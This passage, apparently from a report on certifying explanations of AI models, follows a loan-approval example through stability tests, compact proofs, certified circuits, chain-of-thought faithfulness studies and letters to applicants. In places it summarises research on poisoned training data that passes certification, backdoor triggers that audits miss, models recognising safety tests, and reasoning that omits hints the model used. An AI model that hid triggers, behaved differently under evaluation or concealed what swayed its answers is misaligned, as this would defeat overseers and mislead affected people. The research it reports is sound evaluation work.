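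| Attacker has tampered with the training data | 0.90 | 0.18 | Passes |

The second and third rows support using two standards, because each catches a failure that the other misses. However, the standards' independence partly comes from how they are defined. The change in weights is the same in January and May because it depends only on the trained model, which did not change.

The last row is more worrying. The attacker could get 88% of chosen messages misclassified, up from 28% without tampering, while accuracy on similarly altered test data rose from 73% to 89%. Shakhovska and colleagues emphasise that the change in weights grew with the strength of the attack, from 0.10 to 0.18. An engineer watching the weights might have noticed, but the change stayed below the paper's own limit of 0.20, so the model would have remained certified.

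### Can free queries find the hidden feature?

The theorem covers only information from the certification data, so it does not apply to an auditor who can tick the empty box and see how the model's answer changes. Twenty-one queries would check one change to each of the twenty features on a single application, and the construction as stated would fail that audit.

Queries are less useful if the hidden behaviour depends on a combination of features. Twenty boxes have 1,140 combinations of three and 184,756 combinations of ten, and free text has far more. Ten thousand random queries would have a 99% chance of missing a trigger that appears in one input in a million. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that choosing each query based on earlier answers does not solve this problem when the trigger is rare enough. It also shows that cryptography can hide a model's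 unsafe behaviour from any evaluator with realistic computing power. Probing the model's internals avoids both problems.

Access to the model's internals doesn't help, though, if the auditor looks only at ordinary inputs. Shakhovska and colleagues also trained a small language model on data in which a rare phrase served as a trigger. The trigger worked 99% of the time once a fifth of one class contained it, yet coverage on ordinary texts barely changed. Attributions computed from the model's internals didn't reveal the trigger either, because none of the audit texts contained the phrase.

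### The case for certifying behaviour instead

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people do not need to see inside a model to trust it. Trusting a model, for Shen, means expecting it to meet a contract, such as an error rate below 5% on a stated population. The evidence comes from behaviour certificates, each of which pairs a piece of evidence with a conclusion about what the model will do. Shen then sets out four levels of access:

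- **Level 0:** people do not know that the model exists.
- **Level 1:** they know about it but can run it only in limited ways.
- **Level 2:** they can run it at will.
- **Level 3:** they can also see how it works.

Shen reasons that level 2 is enough to judge whether a model will meet a contract, because a contract concerns behaviour. Doctors, for example, rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Shen adds that even people who understand a complex model still need to run it, just as engineers still test programs whose code they have read.

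By this definition, the certificate for the lender's rule is a behaviour certificate, because "the model refuses at least 95% of matching applications" is a claim about outputs that a tester can check without seeing the weights. Shen's position is also closer to that of Shakhovska and colleagues than it first appears. They show that a record on fixed data is not enough, whereas level 2 lets the auditor run the model on any data.

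They differ over failures that nobody has thought to test for. Shen admits that running a model at will may take enormous effort before it justifies trust, and that looking inside can reveal faults with much less data. For example, an engineer who finds that a model recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it can predict mistakes on pictures without spoons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) similarly notes that safety tests may show that a safeguard failed but not which part of the model was responsible or how to repair it.

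Shen's main argument also excludes cases where one person uses a model on another and their interests conflict, as they do for the applicant. The applicant has level 1 access at best, with one file and one answer, so any behaviour certificate depends on tests that someone else ran. Shen expects regulation and openness about engineering practices to be crucial in such cases. Shen also accepts that explanations are essential where the law requires them. US credit law requires them for refusals, so even a lender with excellent behaviour certificates would have to give its reasons.

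## Certifying explanations of language models

Suppose the lender replaces its form with a letter in which each applicant describes their finances, and a language model reads the letter and approves or refuses the loan. A tester no longer has a fixed list of twenty features to vary, and the number of possible letters is practically unlimited. Some of the earlier methods still apply. For example, Jin and colleagues measured soft stability on a text classifier. But solvers can't yet handle networks the size of a modern language model, and a list of highlighted words reveals little about how a model weighed a page of text.

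Researchers therefore often explain language models in other ways, either by describing the mechanism inside the network that produces an answer or by treating the model's own written reasoning as the explanation.

### A proof built from a mechanism

A neural network is made of connected components, such as neurons and attention heads (the parts that carry information from one word to another). A circuit is a small set of these components that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they leave it running and replace the output of every other component with a fixed value, such as zero or that component's average output. They call this patching. If the network still shows the behaviour, the circuit is sufficient for it, just as two facts on a form can be sufficient for a refusal.

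Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned an explanation of how a network works into a proof about its accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer had one layer and one attention head. On average, the transformers gave the right answer for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

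The explanation is that the head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. The attention paid to a number t is roughly proportional to

$$e^{1.24\,t},$$

so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. For the input 12, 49, 50, 7, just over three quarters of the attention goes to 50 and nearly all the rest to 49, so the network outputs 50.

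The proof assumes that the parts of the network the explanation leaves out take the most damaging values possible, as a solver does with the free features on a loan form. It then calculates a lower bound on how often the network is right. The table shows results for three of the 102 proof strategies, averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | What it uses from the explanation | Accuracy it guarantees | Arithmetic operations |
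|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | Nothing | 99.92% | About 140 trillion |
| "Cubic" | The network's separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 95.3% | About 34 million |
| "Sub-cubic" | Also that attention rises steadily with the size of the number | 70.2% | About 2 million |

The first proof tests every input. The second checks only inputs with at most three different numbers and infers the results for the rest. The third saves more work by treating all sufficiently small numbers together. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a mechanism, since an accurate explanation gives a tighter bound and a simple one gives a shorter proof.

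The grade also depends on how skillfully the proof is written. Without one rearrangement of the algebra, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% for about the same number of operations. A low guarantee is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, though a high one is strong evidence that the explained parts account for most of what the model does.

The main obstacle to certifying explanations of larger models is that errors compound. These networks compute their attention pattern by multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues replaced each matrix with a simple approximation, each error was small, but the proof had to allow for the worst possible combination. That worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. This network had only one layer, while large language models have dozens.

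### Circuits with guarantees

More recent work certifies the circuit itself instead of the network's accuracy. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require a circuit to match the network on every input in a continuous region Z, such as all slightly altered versions of a few images:

$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert\le\delta\quad\text{for every } z\in Z .$$

Here f_G is the whole network's output, f_C is the output with everything outside the circuit patched, and δ is the largest difference allowed between them. The network and a copy of the circuit receive the same input, and a solver searches for an input on which their outputs differ by more than δ. The deletion algorithm uses this check to shrink the whole network to a circuit, just as it shrank a list of facts about an applicant.

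The algorithm was tested on small networks for four image tasks. When it checked only sampled inputs, 9.5% to 46.5% of the resulting circuits met the standard throughout the region, depending on the task. All of the proved circuits met it, and they were only slightly larger. On small colour photographs, for example, they averaged 19 filters instead of 16. Finding a proved circuit took 3 to 50 minutes on average, while sampling took less than a second.

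Deleting components one at a time can leave useless parts in a circuit because components may cancel each other out. If one component adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing either one changes the answer, so the algorithm keeps both, even though removing them together would change nothing. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, no such pairs remain if the circuit also has to work for a wide enough range of patched values. Circuits found by patching with zeros or averages met this requirement only 33% to 63% of the time.

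Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, apply their method to a language model, but they certify a different property. Researchers usually find a circuit by running a search on a set of examples, and slightly different examples can lead to a different circuit. Anani and colleagues delete each example with probability p, run the search on what is left, and repeat this 1,000 times. As in Anani and Lorenz's earlier work on pixels, a statistical test certifies a component as inside or outside the circuit if more than a share τ of such runs would agree on it, and otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out. With 99.9% confidence, a certified component keeps its status however anyone adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

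$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor .$$

In the main image experiments, p was 0.6 and τ was 0.95, so r was 1 and the guarantee covered a change to a single example. The largest reported radius is 59, which by the formula requires deleting about 99% of the examples in every run. This is possible only with a large set.

The language model was GPT-2 Small, released in 2019 with about 124 million parameters. One task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". On three tasks, the certified circuits had 38% to 75% fewer connections than the ordinary ones, and both kinds were right every time on new prompts of the same type.

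These certificates cover stability, and the image results show that a stable explanation can still be unfaithful to the model. On one set of difficult photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, whereas a faithful account of the network should reproduce its mistakes. Each circuit's accuracy is also measured only on pictures of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. The lender would have the same problem with a circuit for refusals, and would need to test it on approved applicants too.

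### Testing the model's own words

The lender could also copy the reasons for a refusal from the language model's own output. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. This text looks like a record of how the model reached its decision. Researchers usually test whether it really is a record by adding something to the input that changes the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

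Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that answer. One hint only reordered the options, so the text contained no hint for the reasoning to mention. For the other five, Young used two automated judges to measure how often the reasoning acknowledged an influential hint.

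| Hint | Answers it changed | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| "A Stanford professor believes this" | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's hidden data | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| "The grading system expects this" | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| "A leaked answer key gives this" | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
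| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Under the main judge, rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size made little difference. For example, two models with 32 billion parameters each scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

The judges disagreed most about the hint involving the professor. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the answer depended on the hint. The second procedure started with a keyword search and accepted any match, so it would pass reasoning that mentioned the professor but argued for the answer on other grounds. Whether such reasoning is faithful depends on the definition of faithfulness, and here the choice of definition changes the result by 43 percentage points, so a certificate would have to name the judge as well as the model.

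Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. Reordering the options alone moved the answer to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs. If a similar number of the 650 switches in the first row had nothing to do with the hint, omitting the hint from the reasoning was accurate in those cases, and 35.5% is too low.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare for similar reasons. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 39% for the same model and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

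The refused applicant would probably see only the final answer, and the hints appeared much less often there than in the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, they appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If the lender's letter used only the final answer, a good score for the reasoning would be no evidence that the letter was complete.

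The prediction test from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also works on a model's own explanations of its decisions. If the lender refuses 18% of applicants, an observer who always guesses "approve" is right 82% of the time. If reading the model's reasons raises this to 91%, they halve the observer's errors, which shows that they carry information about the model. They could still omit a factor that rarely matters but decided this applicant's case.

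Developers can also design a system so that its stated reasoning produces the answer. Young cites Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates the question into a short program and ordinary software runs it. A lender could have the model extract the debt ratio and missed payments from each letter and then apply a fixed points table. The table would be a true account of the decision given those facts, and a tester would only have to check how accurately the model extracts them. This works only when someone can write the decision as a program.

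### What an average rate says about one letter

A rate of 70% means that when a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged it seven times in ten. The applicant wants to know the reverse. If the explanation doesn't mention their postcode, how likely is it that the postcode decided the case anyway? The answer also depends on how often postcodes decide cases. Suppose the model mentions the postcode in 70% of the cases it decides and never otherwise. Among 10,000 letters, the numbers would be:

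| Cases the postcode decides | Letters that don't mention it | Of these, decided by the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 9,930 | 30 (0.3%) |
| 3,000 (30%) | 7,900 | 900 (11%) |
| 8,000 (80%) | 4,400 | 2,400 (55%) |

So with the same 70%, the chance that the postcode mattered when the letter doesn't mention it could be 0.3% or 55%. The lender can't tell which row applies without testing how often the postcode matters, and if it could run that test for every applicant, it wouldn't need the model's explanation.

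The 70% may not apply to postcodes either, because how often models acknowledge hints varies with the type of hint. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged 84.9% of influential hints overall but only 16.7% of those about its own previous answer. Young also cites Cornish and Rogers's study of logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A postcode in a letter is not much like a leaked answer key, and no one has a complete list of what might sway a model reading a page of text.

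A large enough test on real letters could support a claim about coverage, such as "the model's reasons mention the postcode in at least 95% of the cases it decides". For a single applicant, a tester can skip the explanation and rerun the decision. If the model still refuses the same letter with each of 59 randomly drawn postcodes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of postcodes would have led to a refusal. (Language models can answer the same question differently on different runs, so the claim has to cover that variation too.)

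The tester can also treat the stated reasons as a rule, such as "high debts and a recent missed payment", and run the usual sampling test on other applicants' letters that report both. If the tester uses another language model to identify these letters, its mistakes affect the result.

### Turning internal activity into text

The model's written reasoning may omit something that its internal activity reveals. At each word, a language model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developed at Anthropic that translates these numbers into English. One language model writes a description of the activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two train together to make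 the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. In the versions tested, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

This percentage measures a kind of fidelity but doesn't show that the descriptions are true. The two models could develop a private code, as Merlin and Arthur did with patches of sea and sky. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The activations rebuilt from these altered descriptions were only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

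Many of the details are nonetheless false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the model's input text and found false ones at a "substantial rate", which stayed about the same throughout training. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records cited a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to verify individual claims, which a certificate would require.

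Anyone can reread the passage to make those checks, but claims about what the model believes are harder to test. One such claim is that a model has recognised it is in a safety test, which matters because it may then behave better than usual. The researchers took 50 random words from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any of the tool's 50 descriptions suggested such awareness. The tool flagged evaluations more often than real use, and flagged evaluations less often after the researchers made them more realistic. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations.

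Even if both flags count as false alarms, 50 conversations is a small sample. By the Clopper–Pearson method, the true false-alarm rate for such conversations could be as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence. Certifying that a model had *not* recognised a test would depend on how often the tool misses cases where the model had recognised one. That rate is unknown because nobody can observe the model's beliefs directly.

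Anthropic already uses tools of this kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published in December, reports that monitors now in use rely on translations of internal activity, but that these are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, as Google DeepMind's team did a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey adds that monitors based on internal activity are becoming more urgent because written reasoning may reveal less as models improve. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

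A tool that makes many errors can still suggest where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and descriptions of its activity suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. Engineers then searched the training data and found translated questions paired with untranslated answers. For the refused applicant, a description might suggest that the postcode mattered, and the tester could then check by rerunning the letter with other postcodes.

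## Presenting a certified explanation to different readers

The specimen certificate for the lender's rule has nine entries, and few refused applicants would read them all. Suppose the rule has passed its test, with the model refusing 978 of 1,000 sampled applications that meet both of the rule's conditions. The lender now has to report this result to the engineers who maintain the model, the loan officers who can overrule it, the auditor who inspects the lender, and the applicant.

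Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020) write in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* that developers use explanation methods to debug their models, but that much of the research on these methods has yet to reach end users or regulators. They report on a day-long workshop held with the Partnership on AI, an organisation whose partners include technology companies and civil society groups. The 33 participants were 15 machine-learning developers, nine policymakers, six legal experts and three designers. One policymaker found it "unsettling" that technical researchers try to expose a model's internals without a clear objective.

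### What each reader has to decide

Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, want military analysts who must quickly judge an unfamiliar AI system to have calibrated trust in it, which means accepting its correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. They borrow a checklist from communication research: who says what, in what form, to whom, with what effect, in what circumstances and for what purpose. For the lender, the most useful item is the purpose, because it determines how much of the certificate each reader needs.

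| Reader | Decision | What matters most | Parts of the certificate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Whether to release, repair or retrain the model | Where the rule fails | All of it, plus every exception |
| Loan officer | Whether to uphold this refusal | Whether the rule holds for applicants like this one | The reason, the test result, the known exceptions and the "not claimed" entry |
| Auditor | Whether to accept the lender's claim | Whether someone else can repeat the test | All of it, plus a record of every attempt |
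| Applicant | Whether to correct an error, appeal or reapply | Whether the reason is true of the model, and the facts true of the applicant | The reason, the result in plain words, what it does not mean and whom to contact |

A developer learns more from the 22 exceptions than from the 978 refusals. All 22 applicants had offered a house as security, and the lender may not want to approve such applicants no matter how much they owe. Developers also need a way to act on what they find. One workshop participant described language models that confused Paris Hilton with Hilton Hotels and the city of Paris, in an organisation that had no procedure for correcting such errors.

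The loan officer is a domain expert who knows lending but perhaps not statistics. Participants from healthcare told the workshop that clinicians have to know how a model fails before they feel comfortable overruling it. Another participant warned that front-line staff who cannot overrule a model become sceptical of it. In *Explanations for Experts via Guarantees and Domain Knowledge*, Wong, who helped to develop the stability certificates for highlighted features, argues that experts have largely stayed away from machine-learning explanations because it is often unclear exactly what the explanations mean, and proposes certified guarantees as part of the remedy. But a precise claim can still fail to answer the expert's question. In *The effect of explainable AI and uncertainty quantification* (2025), a study of 131 medical students in Singapore and China, explanations and uncertainty estimates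 made AI tools more usable, but the results also suggested that explanations need to be clinically relevant and that uncertainty needs to be put in context.

Staff also need training. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and The Alan Turing Institute, advises organisations in *Task 5* to teach staff about confidence intervals and error bars. It also advises warning them against deferring to the system or ignoring it out of general distrust. The guidance has been under review since a change in the law in June 2025.

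An auditor has to assume that the lender might have selected favorable evidence, so the most important entries are those that guard against this, such as the date the lender fixed the rule and the number of rules that failed before this one passed. Without them, the auditor can't rule out that the lender tested many rules and reported one that passed at 95% confidence by chance.

Participants in the workshop discussed a tool that screens applications to rent a flat and gives reasons for refusals. The applicant has the least information and the most at stake. Participants expected brokers and well-informed applicants to use the reasons to improve their next application, and disadvantaged applicants to keep being rejected. They thought less expert readers could most easily act on counterfactuals about significant factors. One participant suggested that a doctor should explain a model's diagnosis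 in conversation and give the statistics only if the patient asks.

### Why a job title is not enough

Sorting readers by role has critics, and NIST's principle that an explanation should be meaningful to its audience doesn't settle how to define an audience. The ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* lists the audience as only one of five factors that affect what people want to know. The others are the domain (which the ICO calls "perhaps the most crucial"), the impact of the decision, the type of data and the urgency. The type of data matters because someone refused a loan over their spending may want to know what to change, whereas a patient can't change the genetic data behind a diagnosis and may mainly want reassurance that the system is reliable.

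People in the same role also differ in what they already know. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) recruited people without expertise in the subjects it tested, but asked how familiar they were with each question. Those who already knew the answer could check the AI's answer without an explanation, and they did very well when shown only a summary of its reasoning. The refused applicant could be in a similar position, since they may know better than a loan officer whether they missed a payment.

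Readers also differ in their skill with numbers, whatever their role. An applicant might be a statistician, and an auditor might be a lawyer who has never seen a confidence interval. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Communication in Time Series Predictions* (2024), people estimated uncertainty from several kinds of chart, and the more numerate made fewer errors across all the designs. In a second study, 31 participants reported lacking the information they needed in about a third of the estimation tasks.

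The roles are therefore more useful for choosing what readers see first than for restricting what they can see. The ICO's *Task 6* recommends layered explanations, with the most relevant information at the top and the rest easy to access, to avoid overloading readers. It also advises letting people discuss the decision with a competent person. For the lender, this could mean a one-page letter with a telephone number and a link to the full certificate. Layers also make it harder for the lender to hide a weak test behind a simple letter, because any applicant can pass the full certificate to an adviser.

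### How much detail helps

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, write that an explanation can be simplified by making it less sound or less complete. An explanation is sound to the extent that everything in it is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system. They gave 17 people without a background in computer science up to eight songs each from a music recommender, with paper sheets explaining the choices.

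The recommender picked songs by a vote among 100 decision trees. The soundest sheets showed a sample of these trees, and the least sound showed a much simpler model that imitated the vote using only one feature. The more complete sheets added information such as the system's certainty and a diagram of the whole process. Participants then described how the recommender worked.

| Explanation | Understanding | Trust and effort |
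|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Three of the four best scores | Most trusted |
| Medium on both | Mostly near the bottom | Poor value for the effort |
| Sound but incomplete | Among the worst | More trusted, but poor value for the effort |
| Complete but unsound | Second-best average | Least trusted, but the best value for the effort |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to be the best compromise and the fullest one to overwhelm people. With only four or five people in each group, the results are suggestive at most, but they count against the assumption that a shorter explanation is always easier to understand. Participants also noticed that the oversimplified version couldn't be complete (one complained, "It says loudness again"), which seems to have reduced their trust in the system somewhat.

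The lender's rule is sound if it passes its test, but it is far from complete, because it covers only applications that meet two conditions. Readers may guess at the rest. Every participant in the music study assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, although they all had a full list of its inputs. A refused applicant might likewise suspect that the lender used their surname. The second layer could list all twenty facts that the model uses, so that the applicant can check whether their surname is one of them.

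Only two of the 17 participants mentioned the system's certainty, once each. Printing a percentage on a letter therefore doesn't ensure that anyone will consider it.

### Whether stated uncertainty changes what people believe

An explanation can raise trust without improving understanding. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of an optimisation system, given as pictures, rules or ordinary language, on 213 people. All three formats increased trust, with no significant differences between them, but they did not consistently improve ratings of how understandable and predictable the system was.

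Clear writing can have the same effect. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, showed people pairs of AI-written answers, one of which was objectively better. Many participants preferred the worse answer when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. Applicants might therefore trust a fluent letter with a false reason more than a cautious letter with a true one, so the lender shouldn't judge its letters by how much applicants trust them.

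Explaining uncertainty has had mixed results. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people made decisions with AI advice. One group saw explanations of the AI's verdicts, another saw explanations of its uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Their average confidence in their own decisions was 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and their self-reported reliance on the AI didn't differ significantly either. People were 0.2 to 0.4 points less confident when the AI was less certain. When its advice was wrong, their confidence fell by only 0.04 to 0.22 points, and it fell least in the group that saw explanations of uncertainty.

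Wang (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, got a better result with medical experts. Wang's method divides a prediction's uncertainty among the patient's features, which can show a doctor what further test would reduce it. Compared with an uncertainty score alone, these explanations made the experts more confident in correct predictions and less confident in wrong ones. The result may differ from the previous study's because the readers were experts, or because a doctor can order another test.

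Both studies concerned the uncertainty of a prediction, whereas *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) showed people a score for the explanation. A model answered questions about photographs that the participants could not see, and explained each answer. For one photograph, it wrongly answered "noon" instead of "afternoon", citing a clock and the position of the shadows.

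The score had two parts. To calculate the first, software turned the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the photograph and used another model to check them. Half of the details in the "noon" explanation were correct, so it scored 0.50. The second part measured how well the explanation ruled out other answers. The software rated the explanation's support for "noon" at 0.98 and for "afternoon" at 0.72, with almost none for the other two options, so "noon" had 0.57 of the total. Participants who saw the product of the two parts were 11.1 percentage points better at judging whether the model was right, and they believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often. Descriptions in words worked even better than scores.

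This is encouraging evidence that people can use information about an explanation's quality. But He and colleagues checked each explanation against the photograph, so a false detail was a clue that the answer was wrong. The lender's tester checks the explanation against the model, so a high score is not evidence that the applicant would have defaulted, and readers who treated it as such would trust the refusal too much. Even for photographs, the score was not always a reliable guide. When GPT-4o answered questions about pictures taken by blind and low-vision people, its correct answers had slightly lower scores on average than its wrong ones.

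Lenders may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *Explainability + Trust*, a design guide from Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) group, accepts that it may lower trust in a particular prediction, but suggests that people may rely on the product more in the long run because they are less likely to expect too much and be disappointed. This is advice, not an experimental result. Wang's experiment suggests that it is better to lower trust only where the system is likely to be wrong than to try to keep it high everywhere.

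### "95% confidence" or "96 of 100 applications"

The 95% is a property of the test, while the 96 of 100 describes the model and comes from the lower bound of 96.9% on the rule's precision.

Tomsett and colleagues note that people seem to use words such as "sure" and "confident" for uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, and "chance" or "probability" for inherently unpredictable events. By that usage, "95% confidence" suggests that the reader should be 95% sure of the explanation, an interpretation the specimen certificate explicitly rules out.

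A count avoids this problem if it names what the tester counted. The sheets in the music study gave the same figure as a count and as a percentage. One sheet stated that the computer had predicted 93 times out of 100 that the listener would like the song, and that it was "93% confident". The 93 were votes by decision trees, but a listener could easily have thought that similar listeners enjoy 93 of every 100 such songs, which the votes do not show.

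"Similar applications" is also vague. The applicant may take it to mean applications from people with the same job, savings and family, but the test covered everyone with high debts and a missed payment. "Applications with both of these" is only slightly longer and less likely to be misread.

In the first layer, the lender could just report the test result: "When we tested 1,000 past applications with both of these, our system refused 978." It would need to give a confidence level only if it made a claim about untested applications, such as "at least 96 of every 100." In that case, it should round 96.9 down to 96, because the test does not support 97 at the stated confidence.

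Google PAIR warns that novices may not know whether a figure such as 80% is high or low, and that most users can't act on the difference between 85.8% and 87%. Printing the overall refusal rate, 18 in every 100, would help novices see that 978 of 1,000 is unusual. Categories such as "high" and "low" are easier to read, but whoever sets the cut-offs controls the impression they give. The lender could combine words and numbers by writing "nearly always" followed by the count.

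### Choosing a picture

Every common way of drawing an explanation is easy to misread. The table lists one misreading for each format and a change that might prevent it.

| Figure | Possible misreading | Change that might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Bar chart of feature scores | The longest bar is certainly the main reason, and its effect is large | Use the same scale on every chart, and mark the refusal limit |
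| Bar chart with intervals | The interval is the range of the applicant's chance of default | Label it "range for this score" |
| Heat map with uncertified areas in grey | The grey areas don't matter | Use stripes, and label them "not established" |
| Dot plot of tested applications | The dots are borrowers who defaulted, or the empty ones are the applicant's remaining chance of a loan | Label every group of dots "refused" or "approved" |
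| Decision path | The "no" branch leads to approval | End the branch with "not tested" |

Bar charts can mislead readers when their scales vary. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), eight participants who used SHAP charts said the visualisations confused them very much, and all eight complained about inconsistent scales. The software draws a long bar for each feature even when all the contributions are small, so a reader who doesn't check the numbers may think every feature matters a great deal. For example, a debt ratio that adds 14 points to the applicant's estimate could look the same as one that adds 0.14.

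An interval shows that a score is an estimate, but many people can't read the usual symbols for one. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) tried to show the public the uncertainty in the scores that explained wine quality. In a pilot study, many people had difficulty learning to read violin plots, which use the width of a shape to show how likely each value is. The researchers replaced the plots with a single number, half the width of a 90% interval. The lender could print "14 points, give or take 4" for the debt ratio. If the missed payment had "10 points, give or take 4", the letter shouldn't rank the two reasons unless a ranking test had confirmed their order.

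The method for certifying pixels in a heat map leaves some of them undecided. If these are shown in grey, they look like background, and a reader is likely to mistake them for unimportant pixels. On a loan form, the same mistake could lead an applicant to ignore a box that the lender could not rule out as a factor.

Dot plots suit a sampling test because each dot can stand for one tested application. Google PAIR cites a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which showing uncertainty as dots improved decisions about public transport, although travellers deciding when to leave have a different problem from applicants deciding whether to appeal. A decision path suits the lender's rule, which has only two conditions. But readers may mistake it for a diagram of the model's own steps, when the model could have reached the same refusal another way.

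### What a seal would cover

A lender whose explanations pass an outside test might want to print a seal on its letters, and the seal could well raise trust. Łajewska and Balog found that naming the source of an answer had the strongest positive effect on trust for factual and technical questions, and Google PAIR suggests that third parties whom users already trust can help a new product gain trust.

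Applicants may wrongly assume that a certified explanation means the decision itself is certified. Even specialists can make a similar mistake. All the participants in the user study for *FINCH* (2025), a tool that draws how combinations of features affect a prediction, had extensive experience of machine learning. One still thought at first that the display of the explanation's uncertainty showed how uncertain the model's prediction was. An applicant who sees "Certified" at the top of a refusal letter has even less reason to suspect that the word applies only to the explanation.

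This could harm the applicant when the explanation is correct but the file contains an error, such as someone else's missed payment. The applicant should then appeal, but may not bother if the seal persuades them that an independent body has approved the refusal.

The lender can reduce the risk by putting the seal next to the stated reason, with a label such as "Reason tested. Decision not reviewed." To test whether this works, it could give one group of volunteers a letter with the seal and another group the same letter without it, tell both groups that the missed payment is an error, and ask whether they would appeal. If fewer people in the first group would appeal, the seal is discouraging people from contesting errors.

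### A shorter reason needs its own test

Explanations for general readers are usually shortened, and the shortened version may no longer be the one that was certified. For example, "Your debts were too high" covers everyone with a debt ratio above 45%, including people who have never missed a payment. If the model refuses only 43% of this group, the explanation is easier to read than the original rule but falls far short of the required 95%.

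Leaving out the numbers can have a similar effect. "High debts and a recent missed payment" has two conditions, like the certified rule, but some readers will include people with a ratio of 38% or a payment missed two years ago. The tester can measure this by asking volunteers which applications in a random sample the shortened text describes, then submitting the ones they choose to the model. If the model refuses only 88% of them, the shortened text has a precision of 88% as people understand it, even though the original rule passed.

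A longer reason also needs a new test. After seeing that all 22 exceptions had offered a house as security, the lender might add "and no house offered as security" to the rule. Because the lender wrote the longer rule to fit the original sample, it has to test that rule on a fresh one. Certifying 99% precision at 95% confidence takes 299 applications without an exception. To report both results together with a total chance of error of 5%, the lender can test each claim at 97.5% confidence. The second test then needs 368 applications, and the lower bound for the original rule falls from 96.9% to 96.7%.

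Wording can also change the claim. "We refused you *because* of your debts and a missed payment" suggests that the refusal depended on those facts. The test showed only that the model nearly always refuses people who have both, so it might still have refused this applicant without one of them. Similarly, "reduce your debts to below 45% of your income and we will approve you" is a counterfactual, which needs its own check. The lender can check it for the current model with a single query, by changing the ratio to 44% and resubmitting the form.

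### The certificate in four versions

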